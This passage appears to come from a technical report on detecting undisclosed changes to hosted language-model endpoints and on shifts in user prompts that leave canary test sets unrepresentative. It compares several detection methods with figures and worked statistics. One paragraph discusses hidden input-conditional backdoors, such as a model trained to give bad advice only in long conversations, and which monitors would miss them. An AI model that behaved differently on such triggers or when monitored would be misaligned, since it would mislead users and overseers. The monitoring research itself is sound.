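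This similarity measure can miss differences in which words appear together. Suppose one system answers "red car" half the time and "blue bus" the other half, while another answers "red bus" and "blue car" equally often. Each word is equally common at each position in both systems, so the distance is zero although the systems never give the same answer. Other measures would eventually detect any difference, but they need many more samples. For example, counting only exact matches is useless when no two long answers are the same. Gao and colleagues accepted the limitation because the simpler measure detected common changes with few samples.

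In their main experiment, they asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages. With an average of ten answers per prompt, each at most 50 tokens long, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions, at a false alarm rate of 5%. (A watermark is a statistical pattern in word choice that lets a provider recognise its model's text.) The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 endpoints, each one model at one provider. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar.

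In a smaller experiment, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code and tested it with the Wikipedia prompts. After a single pass through 1,000 examples, or 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though no prompt concerned code. They concluded that it is hard to confine the effects of full fine-tuning to one kind of text. However, the test detected changes sooner and more often when the training text resembled the prompts.

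An independent check by Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, was less encouraging. They trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions. Even with 10,000 training answers from each version, the classifiers were only about 49% to 52% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. Model Equality Testing did little better on smaller models, with power below 20% and usually close to the 5% false alarm rate. The gap from the original study is hard to explain because the set-up was almost the same, though that study's median power of 77.4% can hide weak results for particular models. Quantization may have little detectable effect on a model's text even if it alters every weight.

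### One letter in, one token out

A sampled answer shows only which token was drawn, so it reveals little about the model's probabilities. Some providers also return log probabilities, or logprobs, for the most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues, whose hourly checks of 189 endpoints used the strict alarm threshold described earlier, work directly with these values in a method they call logprob tracking.

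They send the prompt "x", ask for one token of output and record the logprobs that come with it, between 5 and 20 of them depending on the provider. The values fluctuate from one request to the next, so the method compares averages over N requests in each period:

S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |āᵢ(after) − āᵢ(before)|

where āᵢ is the average logprob of token i and n is the number of different tokens seen in either period. When a token is missing from one request's list, they fill in the lowest value on that list, because the true value cannot be higher.

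Suppose three tokens have average logprobs of −0.12, −2.50 and −4.00 before an update and −0.14, −2.30 and −4.30 after it. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.20 and 0.30, so their mean, S, is about 0.17. A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a value that large. The tester pools the requests from both periods, splits them at random into two equal groups, recalculates S and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the original. If only 1% of them reach 0.17, a change in the model is a much better explanation than noise.

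The same update would be very hard to see in sampled answers. The most common token's probability falls from 88.7% to 86.9%, and by the earlier formula for comparing two rates, an 80% chance of detecting that drop requires about 5,400 answers before the update and 5,400 after. Ten logprob readings before and ten after can be enough if they fluctuate by much less than the shift.

### How small a change the method detects

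To compare detectors, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It takes an open model and makes 58 altered copies of it, each change twice as strong as the one before:

| Type of change | Range | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1 to 512 steps, one conversation per step | 10 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1 to 512 steps | 10 |
| Pruning the smallest weights | about 0.1% of weights to all of them | 11 |
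| Pruning random weights | about 0.1% of weights to all of them | 11 |
| Random noise added to every weight | standard deviation from 0.00003 to 1 | 16 |

They applied this to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 copies. They tested each copy against its original 1,000 times, and each original against itself 1,000 times. The score is the AUC, the probability that a test on a changed model gives a higher reading than a test on an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

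| Method | What it sends | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | "x", one output token | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU subset | 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts, 50 output tokens | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The algebra questions from MMLU, a test of a model's general knowledge, did well here partly because Chauvin and colleagues compared accuracy question by question, so gains on one question could not cancel losses on another. The result also supports the argument about weights, since questions on abstract algebra detected fine-tuning on ordinary chat conversations. The advantage in cost is clear, at a factor of more than 2,000, but the advantage in accuracy is uncertain because the intervals for the top two methods overlap a good deal.

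The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices and one pass through each method's prompts every hour. A complete test needs ten passes from each period, so an operator who pays 14 cents a year waits ten hours for enough new readings.

Longer prompts hardly helped. Of the 16 prompts that Chauvin and colleagues tried, the longest, at 33 tokens, improved the AUC by about 0.01 over the single letter. The methods differed far more in the smallest change they could detect. Model Equality Testing reached an AUC of 0.9 only when random or targeted pruning removed half of the weights. The algebra questions reached it when pruning removed a sixteenth, and logprob tracking reached it at about a thousandth, the smallest fraction tested.

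On the 189 commercial endpoints, the hourly checks found 37 suspected changes over more than four months, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of them affected open models, whose users might expect the published weights to stay the same. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no change in a combined 6.9 years of tracking. At the average rate, they would have had about six changes, with around a 0.3% chance of having none, so they seem to have changed less often than most.

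Nobody has confirmed what caused the 37 alarms. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about some of the earlier alarms, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmed cases, the method's real false alarm rate and the number of changes it missed are unknown.

### Why a near-tie is so sensitive

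Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter return logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses only the model's answers and aims for sensitivity similar to that of logprob-based detection. The method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), uses border inputs, which are prompts on which two or more tokens tie as the model's most likely next token.

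Imagine a coin balanced on its edge: the slightest push decides which way it falls. The mathematical version is a signal-to-noise ratio. Let h be the direction in which an update moves the weights, J the matrix of how strongly each logit responds to each weight, p the probabilities of the tokens and T the temperature. Then

SNR²(h) = (1/T²) × hᵀJᵀ Σ(p) Jh

where Σ(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ measures how much the sampled token varies from draw to draw. A higher ratio means that fewer samples are enough. With only two tokens in play, the formula reduces to

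SNR² = p(1 − p) × d² / T²

where p is now the probability of the first token and d is how far the update moves the two logits apart, per unit of change in the weights.

Lowering the temperature increases 1/T² but also affects p. If one token leads by a gap g, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as exp(−g/T), faster than 1/T² grows. The ratio goes to zero because the model gives the same answer every time and a small update cannot change it. If the two tokens tie, p stays at one half and the ratio is d²/(4T²), which grows without limit. Halving the temperature then cuts the number of samples needed to a quarter.

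Suppose an update raises the first token's logit by 0.1. Its probability changes as follows:

| Temperature | If the tokens were tied | If the first token led by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 52.5% | 73.1% to 75.0% |
| 0.1 | 50% to 73.1% | 99.995% to 99.998% |
| 0.01 | 50% to 99.995% | practically 100% both times |

The theorem requires the update to push the tied tokens apart. Chauvin and colleagues prove that an update in a randomly chosen direction does so with 100% probability. However, providers do not choose updates at random, and a system that treats only some inputs differently can leave a tie unchanged.

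Rounding makes exact ties between logits fairly common, though in theory they should almost never occur. The rounding differences between batches that produced the varied Feynman answers also help decide which tied token the model outputs. An operator finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that get more than one answer. Three tries expose an even tie 75% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues tried up to 2,000 prompts on each of 131 endpoints from 34 providers and found at least one border input on 76% of them, not counting endpoints that must reason before they answer.

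### How often the test misses a broken tie

In its simplest form, B3IT raises an alarm if any token appears in the baseline answers but not in the new ones, or the other way round. Let k₁ and k₂ be the numbers of tied tokens before and after the change, and let c be the number that belong to both groups. With n₁ baseline answers and n₂ new ones,

P(miss) ≤ (c/k₁)^n₁ × (c/k₂)^n₂

because the test can only miss if every answer in both samples happens to be one of the shared tokens.

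If a model used to answer a prompt with "A" or "B" equally often and an update leaves only "A", then k₁ is 2, k₂ and c are both 1, and the bound is (1/2)^n₁. The new answers are all "A", so the test misses the change only if the baseline answers were all "A" too. The probability of a miss is 12.5% with three baseline answers, about 0.1% with ten, and less than one in a million billion with fifty. Collecting more answers after the update does not reduce this probability.

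Collecting more answers per prompt reduces false alarms. If the model has not changed and two answers are equally likely, three new answers will all be the same 25% of the time, and the simple rule will wrongly report that a token has vanished. With five border inputs, at least one will give a false alarm 76% of the time. The rule also lacks the adjustable threshold needed to calculate an AUC. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore measured the average distance between the old and new shares of each answer, using five prompts with three new answers each. For the same total of fifty requests, sampling five prompts ten times each worked better than sampling one prompt fifty times.

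On TinyChange, which now has nine models and a wider range of changes, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a yearly cost of $2.20. Model Equality Testing reached only 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 to reach 0.88. B3IT still scored 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning. It costs more than logprob tracking, which costs 14 cents, because it uses 15 requests an hour instead of one. The cost per request is about the same.

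Chauvin and colleagues also searched 93 commercial endpoints, found border inputs on 53, and queried those 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. If tied answers are equally likely and each response is independent, an unchanged endpoint would reach 0.5 by chance on about one day in a thousand, and practically never on four days in a row.

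Eight endpoints showed such a change. The public changelog of the provider Together AI confirms one of these alarms, recording that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two more alarms, for a DeepSeek model at other providers, may reflect a similar swap. The assumption that ties are even and independent remains a weak point, because server load influences which token the model outputs. A lasting change in a provider's traffic could therefore look like a change in its model.

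### Fixed prompts that suit every model

A border input for one model is usually useless for another. Chauvin and colleagues found that a prompt that was a border input at one provider had 2.4 times higher odds of being one at another provider serving the same model, but only 1.07 times higher odds if the other provider served a different model. After a real change, the operator has to search for new border inputs.

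Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, avoid this by using the same ordinary prompts everywhere. Their system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests to take one "fingerprint" of an endpoint. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers (an embedding) that places answers with similar meanings close together. For each prompt, the system then calculates the energy distance between old answers X and new answers Y:

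E = 2 × (average distance between an X and a Y) − (average distance between two Xs) − (average distance between two Ys)

It adds the results for all the prompts, and a permutation test turns the total into a p-value.

Repeating such a test every few hours would soon produce false alarms, so Leshin and colleagues combine the p-values into a running measure of evidence, called an e-value. If nothing has changed, its average is at most 1, so an unchanged endpoint has at most a 5% chance of producing an e-value of 20 or more at a given check. Weak evidence from many fingerprints can together trigger an alarm. The latest fingerprint then becomes the new baseline.

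Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they hosted themselves, taking one fingerprint an hour. It detected four changes at the next fingerprint: a switch from Qwen to Llama, a newer version of Qwen, different serving software, and 8-bit weights in a 14-billion-parameter model. A reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect. The 8-bit result contrasts with the failures Cai and colleagues reported, but Leshin and colleagues tested only one example of each type of change.

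Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, use even simpler measurements. They ask a model for thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets, and then record features such as the word count or how positive the language is. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets of values through the statistic

D = maxₓ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

where F(x) is the share of texts with a value of at most x. If 40% of the old texts and 55% of the new ones have up to 100 words, and the gap is no larger at any other length, D is 0.15.

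Dima and colleagues tried the test on four pairs of neighbouring OpenAI models, with 22,000 texts from each model. Using a measure of how predictable the text is, the test distinguished the models in all four pairs and raised no false alarm when they compared two halves of one model's output. They then mixed texts from two models to imitate an update that arrives partway through data collection. With 11,000 texts in each mixture, the test using word count detected a three-percentage-point difference in the mix 97% of the time but never detected a two-point difference. With 22,000 texts, it detected a two-point difference 84% of the time but never detected a one-point difference.

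The test missed the 1% change because replacing 1% of the texts can raise D by at most 0.01, and with 22,000 texts on each side, an alarm requires a D of about 0.013. Even if the two models never wrote texts of the same length, the operator would need about 37,000 texts from each period to detect a 1% change, and about 58,000 to detect a fault in 0.8% of requests, like Claude's routing fault. The absence of any alarms at 1% is odd, since a test with a 5% false alarm rate should raise a few by chance. The mixtures probably shared most of their texts, which would remove much of the random variation that a live monitor faces.

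Dima and colleagues also added a line to the system prompt of Llama 3 70B, telling it to ignore a statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". The test detected the change with very high confidence from 3,000 book reviews per version, although the individual reviews looked normal. General prompts can therefore reveal some changes to the deployment path as well as to the weights.

### Alarms without an explanation

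The same experiment shows that such an alarm reveals little about its cause. A second version of the added line used "brightest and happiest" instead. The average sentiment of the reviews, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.584 with the original system prompt, 0.420 with the sad line and 0.480 with the happy one. Because the happy line also lowered sentiment, an operator who tried to infer that instruction from the direction of the shift would have guessed wrong.

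An alarm can also occur when the answers are no better or worse. Chauvin and colleagues saw token names change on one endpoint at the provider Chutes while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts text to tokens and back. When Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint at Parasail in December 2025, Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. That alarm was correct, but nothing in the account suggests that customers got worse answers.

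In November 2025, almost every fingerprint of a Kimi K2 model served by the provider DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the same model served by its developer, Moonshot, showed no changes. DeepInfra may have altered its service many times, or it may have been spreading requests over dissimilar machines all along. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot clearly distinguish between these explanations.

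Chauvin and colleagues argue that users should hear about any systematic change, because even a harmless one can prevent researchers from reproducing a result. They also recommend using their cheap test to decide when to run a more thorough one. This is sensible, but whoever designs the thorough test must still decide which prompts to include and how to score them.

### Changes that leave the first token alone

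Logprob tracking and B3IT normally read a single token, which is why they cost so little to run. Chauvin and colleagues believe that the vast majority of realistic changes affect that token. This is plausible for changes to the weights, but less so for changes elsewhere in the deployment path. A prompt of just the letter "x" has no conversation history, so it could not have revealed the idle-session bug in Claude Code. A fault in the step that samples the token, like one of Claude's serving faults in 2025, might not affect logprobs if the server calculates them before that step.

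B3IT is also harder to use on models that reason before they answer, because their first token belongs to the reasoning. Amazon Bedrock hid the reasoning on two endpoints, so B3IT had no token to check. On some other endpoints, B3IT works only if the operator pays for up to 2,048 reasoning tokens per request.

Provider rules can also hinder these methods. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own interface. At the prices above, this would raise the yearly cost of logprob tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70, which is still very little. A ban on temperature 0, such as the one for Claude Opus 5, harms B3IT more. At temperature 1, the update in the earlier example moves a tied token's probability only from 50% to 52.5%, so the border input loses nearly all its advantage. All of these methods also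 assume that the provider treats monitoring queries like any other request.

### Changes that hardly move the weights

Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, is the hardest change in TinyChange to detect. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small correction, which is the product of two narrow matrices, for selected parts of the model. Chauvin and colleagues measured how far each kind of training moved the weights of a small Qwen model:

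| Training steps | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 |
| 16 | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 |
| 256 | 0.000014 | 0.0035 |

LoRA took 256 steps to move the model about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. The experiment used the same low learning rate for both, but developers often choose a higher one for LoRA, so real LoRA updates may be easier to detect than the ones tested.

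This weakness is not visible in the average AUC. LoRA accounts for 10 of the 58 copies of each model. If logprob tracking detected the other 48 perfectly and did no better than guessing on LoRA, its average would be (48 × 1 + 10 × 0.5) / 58, or 0.914, almost exactly the reported 0.915. The real split is probably less extreme, because very faint noise is also hard to detect. But an operator whose provider mostly uses LoRA should expect an AUC well below 0.915.

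A more serious gap is that most changes in TinyChange affect the whole model, and none of its 58 copies has a change designed to appear only on certain inputs. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a method detects such changes. If a fifth of the changes providers make depended on the input and left the answer to "x" unchanged, logprob tracking would have an AUC of 0.5 on those, and its average AUC would fall from 0.915 to 0.83.

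Whether a one-letter prompt can reveal an input-conditional change depends on how the provider made the change. If the provider trained the model to give bad advice only in conversations longer than forty turns, the training probably changed weights that the model also uses to answer "x", so logprob tracking might detect the update even though the prompt never triggers the bad advice. An ordinary canary set of single questions, scored for correctness, would miss it. Chauvin and colleagues mention hidden backdoors of this sort as a reason for monitoring, but their benchmark contains none, so measuring how often the method detects them would require testing it on models with deliberately planted backdoors. If the provider instead left the weights alone and sent conversations longer than forty turns to a cheaper model, the answer to "x" would stay the same, and the method could not detect the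 change however sensitive its statistical test was.

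## When users' prompts change: the LENS study and the share of traffic a set represents

Even the sensitive one-letter test cannot detect a change in what users ask, such as when they start asking the travel assistant about visas, because the test's input never changes. How much such a change lowers the success rate depends on the mix of requests.

If wₖ is the share of requests that are of kind k, and sₖ is the success rate on that kind, the overall success rate is

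S = Σₖ wₖ sₖ

Suppose the travel assistant succeeds on 95% of questions about holidays and 60% of questions about visas. When visas make up 10% of traffic, S is 91.5%. When they make up 30%, S falls to 84.5%, even though the assistant is as good as before at both kinds of question. A canary set of holiday questions scores 95% in both periods. A set of 90 holiday and 10 visa questions also misses the drop, scoring 91.5% both times, because its mix is fixed. To track S, the operator has to include visa questions, score each kind separately and weight the scores by current traffic.

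Real traffic can change quickly. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026), coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes some of the change to students' winter holidays and some to an influx of casual users. The holiday effect should reverse, but the effect of the casual users may not. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of traffic in the same three months, so a canary set built around those tasks would have represented a smaller share of traffic by the end of the period.

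The rate of change varies by country, however. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found that the split between work and other uses had barely changed since mid-2024 in India, Nigeria and Pakistan. In Brazil, the split was almost even in early 2023 and moved to about 80% non-work.

Users may also change their habits because the model has changed. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that individual users asked ChatGPT about a steadily wider range of topics, with the range increasing markedly after the release of GPT-4o, and that they asked about health more often. A better model may therefore attract harder questions than the ones in its canary set. New topics can also bring longer conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) gives an average of 3.13 turns for tutoring and 1.35 for translation, so a shift towards tutoring would expose more users to faults that appear only after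 several turns.

### Right answers that go out of date

Facts can also change while users keep asking the same questions, which makes the stored answers wrong. As with the dropped non-stop route, an outdated answer then counts as correct and a current one as wrong, so a model's score falls when its knowledge is updated.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for outdated answers in five popular sets of factual questions. Among questions whose answers can change over time, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers were out of date by July 2025. One set, from 2023, still lists China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong.

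Those figures exclude questions with permanent answers, and they contain some error. Jiang and colleagues found the current answers by automated web search, and human checkers accepted about 90% of a sample. One result also looks too high. In the Natural Questions set, 24.19% of the changeable answers were out of date, and GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer in 24.06% of cases. Imperfect matching of differently worded answers is a more likely explanation than this small model knowing nearly every fact that had changed.

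Outdated documents in a prompt can hide the problem. When one small Qwen model answered from memory, its agreement with current facts was 2.67 percentage points higher than its agreement with the old answer key. When it also received the old passage that came with each question, its agreement with current facts was 12.22 points lower than its agreement with the key. Similarly, if a canary item includes last year's airline timetable, a model may keep getting full marks by answering with last year's flights.

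### How LENS measured shifts in prompts

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied how much real prompts shift and how much the shift harms a model trained on earlier or different prompts. Their method, LENS (LLM Evaluation under Natural prompt Shift), uses WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. They kept the opening prompt and first answer from 479,000 English conversations between April 2023 and May 2024.

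They divided these prompts by time, user group and location. The time periods are twelve equal parts that they call months, and the user groups are based on how early people appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent a day. Each of the 192 settings pairs training prompts from one source with test prompts from a different one. Eight user groups give 8 × 7 = 56 pairs, nine locations give 9 × 8 = 72, and the months supply the other 64.

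In the Tokyo–California setting, for example, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned one copy of a model on prompts and answers from Tokyo and another on those from California. They call the California copy the oracle because its training data came from the same source as the test prompts. Both copies answered 100 new Californian prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. They ran every setting with three base models, Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, for a total of 57,600 comparisons.

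To measure the shift between sources, the LENS study compared 1,000 prompts from each using four statistics. MAUVE best separated real shifts from random variation. It compares how two collections of texts are spread across an embedding space, and a value near 1 means they are very similar. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

| Difference between training and test prompts | Settings | MAUVE | Oracle wins | Other model wins | Ties |
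|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The larger Qwen model was no more robust than the smaller one. In the time settings, both the shift and the oracle's advantage tended to grow with the gap between training and test.

### What the 73% loss means

Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as a "73% average loss" in performance, meaning that the oracle won an average of 73% of comparisons. If the oracle's answers were always slightly better, the loss would be 100%, even if users hardly noticed the difference.

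Changes over time had a modest effect. Excluding ties, the oracle won 54% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if the two models were equally good.

Differences between user groups and between locations apparently did far more harm than changes over time, but the comparison is not fair. In the time settings, the oracle was trained on all months up to the test month, including those used to train the other model. An oracle for month 5 was trained on six months of prompts, three of which might also have been used to train the other model. In the other settings, the oracle was trained only on the test group or location, so it was much more specialised.

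The amount of shift does not explain the difference in loss rates. User groups differed less than time periods on MAUVE, yet their loss rate was twice as high. The MAUVE score between Tokyo and California was 0.54, the same as the average between time periods, but the Tokyo model lost 77% of its comparisons. An operator therefore can't use a drift score alone to estimate how much quality will fall.

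Better training data from one group cannot explain the result either, because each group appears on both sides of the comparison and the oracle almost always performs better. Repetition may be part of the explanation. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes, so an oracle could have learned a template that also appeared in the test. Some location differences may be differences in language, since an example prompt from Paris is in French despite the restriction to English.

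Even so, a win rate of 1% or 2% is surprisingly low for models with the same pretraining, and the result needs replication. In May 2026 the code repository, *pkseeg/lens* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026), still read "Code TBD".

LENS also tested only opening prompts and models with up to 14 billion parameters, so larger general models may cope better. It did not follow one deployed model from old prompts to new ones, so its results cannot be used to predict how far a company's success rate will fall. Its most useful suggestion for operators is that a new customer group or country is a reason to check the canary set, even if the set is only a month old.

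### A hand-made set against live traffic

A study at Microsoft comes closer to the operator's problem. Engineers there often can't read users' requests for privacy reasons, so Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, had a language model label each request inside the protected system. Their tool, ProxyDrift, exports only the labels, which cover 21 properties such as the user's intent, the subject and the expected length of the output. For each property, it compares the labels in a test set with those in live traffic:

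alignment = max(0, 1 − d / d₀)

Here d is the distance between the two distributions, and d₀ is the average distance after randomly shuffling the test set's shares among the labels. If d is 0.3 and d₀ is 0.6, the alignment is 0.5. The overall score is a weighted average that gives less weight to overlapping properties.

An older, hand-made set for testing an agent that creates Excel files scored 0.284 against a week of traffic from April 2026. A synthetic set, which Levit and colleagues generated to match the traffic, scored 0.917. On a scale of 1 to 5, a judging model rated the agent's accuracy at 4.29 on the old set and 3.71 on the synthetic one, so the old set had made the product look better than it was for real users.

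This does not prove that traffic had drifted. The old set's makers designed it to cover the product's functions, so it may never have resembled real use. A language model wrote the requests in the matched set, and any oddities in them could have lowered the scores.

Even a set with a high alignment score can lack combinations of properties that are common in the traffic, because the score compares properties one at a time. One synthetic set scored 0.897 although its properties were all drawn independently, which can produce implausible combinations, such as a legal document in a casual tone.

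### Counting the traffic that no item represents

Teams that can process the text of requests have a more direct method. They convert the canary prompts and a recent sample of traffic into embeddings, group the traffic into clusters, and assign each canary prompt to the nearest cluster. The share of traffic in clusters without a canary prompt estimates how much the set fails to represent. For the travel assistant, a sample of 1,000 requests and a set of 100 items might give:

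| Cluster | Share of traffic | Canary items |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday flights | 42% | 60 |
| Hotels | 26% | 30 |
| Changes and refunds | 14% | 10 |
| Visas | 9% | 0 |
| Rail connections | 6% | 0 |
| Group bookings | 3% | 0 |

The set has no item for 18% of traffic.

The method adapts an older one for comparing traffic with earlier traffic. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, described a system from the monitoring company Fiddler AI that clusters a baseline sample, keeps the cluster centres fixed, and assigns each new text to the nearest centre. It then compares the old shares pᵢ with the new shares qᵢ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

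JSD = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

On a design website, the system flagged a lasting change in search queries in the fifth week of monitoring. Most of the change came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English text, and the cause was an update to how the company's software processed such queries. An apparent change in user behavior can therefore come from the software that handles the queries.

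*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes a similar check for language models, with a default alarm threshold of 0.05. It leaves measuring the check's false alarms and misses to future work. The threshold may be too high for some products. When the travel assistant's visa questions rise from 10% to 30% of traffic, the divergence is 0.032 with natural logarithms and 0.047 with base 2. Both values are below the threshold, so the check would not trigger an alarm, although the success rate has fallen by seven points.

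The same paper also tracks the share of requests that fit no cluster, since a sustained rise suggests that a new topic has appeared. Fiddler's method lacks this signal because it assigns every request to some cluster, however poor the fit.

### Why the uncovered share depends on the clustering

The 18% uncovered share depends heavily on the number of clusters. With only three clusters, visas might merge with refunds, rail with flights, and group bookings with hotels, which would reduce the uncovered share to zero. If each of the 1,000 requests formed its own cluster, 100 canary items would leave at least 90% of them uncovered. An operator should calculate the share for several numbers of clusters and read the requests in the largest uncovered clusters.

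Gupta and colleagues found that using more than six to ten clusters did little to improve sensitivity to drift. They were looking for large shifts between broad categories, so this result is a poor guide to coverage. With ten clusters of equal size, a kind of request that makes up 1% of traffic can go unnoticed in a cluster that already has a canary item.

How well the method detects drift also depends on the embedding. Gupta and colleagues compared six. Word2Vec, an older method based on single words, was generally poor at revealing drift, two others were inconsistent, and none of the three good ones was always best. Embeddings of this kind represent only the text they receive, so a question asked after an idle hour gets the same embedding as one asked immediately. The method would therefore have counted Claude Code's stale sessions as covered. An operator can reduce this problem by adding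 properties such as conversation length and idle time to the clustering.

### Estimating what the sample itself lacks

The 18% is a fair estimate only if the operator wrote the canary set before drawing the sample. If the operator instead builds the set from the sample, with one item for every kind of request in it, the uncovered share is zero by construction. New requests will still bring kinds that the sample lacks. Their share of traffic is the missing mass, and the Good–Turing estimator gives it as

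M ≈ N₁ / n

where n is the number of requests in the sample and N₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once. If 400 requests include 60 such kinds, about 60/400, or 15%, of traffic belongs to kinds absent from the sample.

Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, trace the idea to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma code. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain it intuitively. If we remove each of the 400 requests in turn and compare it with the other 399, 60 are of a kind that does not appear among the rest. Each removed request stands in for a new one, so about 15% of new requests should also be of an unseen kind.

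The uncertainty depends on N₂, the number of kinds that occur twice. One of the 95% intervals that Chang and colleagues compare is

N₁/n ± 1.96 × √(N₁ + 2N₂) / n

If N₂ is 20, the margin is 1.96 × 10 / 400, or 4.9 points, giving a range of about 10% to 20%. This interval is a large-sample approximation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution. The guarantee's margin is 1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n), where γ is the permitted probability of error. For 400 requests and a γ of 5%, the margin is about 26 points, so the guarantee rules out only a missing mass above 41%. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 10,300 requests.

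There are probably many unseen kinds, each rare. A kind that makes up 1% of traffic has less than a 2% chance of being absent from 400 requests, while one that makes up 0.1% has a 67% chance. If every missing kind made up 0.1% of traffic, there would be 150 of them, and a few extra canary items would hardly reduce the gap.

### What the estimate assumes

The formula requires independent draws, but requests from one conversation are not independent. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of request, and each request has a 90% chance of being the same kind as the one before. A run of 400 consecutive requests then contains only about 40 kinds, so 96% of traffic is missing. But because users ask several similar questions in a row, few kinds occur just once, and the estimate of the missing share is only about 1%. Pananjady and colleagues correct this by comparing each request only with those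 far enough away in the sequence. An operator with a full log can instead draw 400 requests at random from the whole month.

The assumption also fails when earlier discoveries guide the search. Software testers use Good–Turing to estimate how likely the next random input is to reveal new program behaviour, and *STADS* (2018) found that the estimates were worst early in testing, when the tool was rapidly changing its inputs in response to what it had found. An operator who finds one visa question and then searches the log for more has the same problem. The extra questions are useful as canary items but do not belong in the count.

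The operator must also sort requests the same way each time. If the 400 requests are sorted into ten broad topics, every topic may occur several times, which makes the estimate zero, whereas if every distinct wording counts as a kind, almost every request is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. Labelling mistakes can also raise the estimate. A language model that wrongly assigns a new label to each of 20 requests can add five percentage points.

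Finally, the estimate describes the traffic at the time of the sample. Suppose the travel company launches a visa application service a month later, and it attracts 20% of requests, all of kinds that never appeared before. If the other 80% keep their old mix, the share of traffic missing from the original sample rises from 15% to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.15, or 32%. The operator could not have predicted this from the old 400 requests. The operator needs a new sample to detect the change, and can use the same sample to refresh the canary set.

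## Estimating which changes a canary set would miss

The missing mass measures how much traffic a sample lacks, but not how many changes to the system a canary set would miss. Three methods from other fields help estimate that number. Software testers add faults to programs on purpose and count how many their tests catch. Ecologists compare two incomplete counts of the same animals. Doctors work out how common a complication could still be when no patient has had it.

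### Breaking the system on purpose

A seeded change is one that the operator makes on purpose to see whether the canary set detects it. This requires a copy of the product that no customer uses. There, the operator can edit the system prompt or drop the conversation history with a few lines of code. A small program between the product and the model can corrupt 1% of answers at random, or send all French questions to a weaker model. Quantization is harder to seed when the model is rented, because the operator doesn't have its weights. The operator can quantize a similar open model instead, but the result may not carry over to the rented one.

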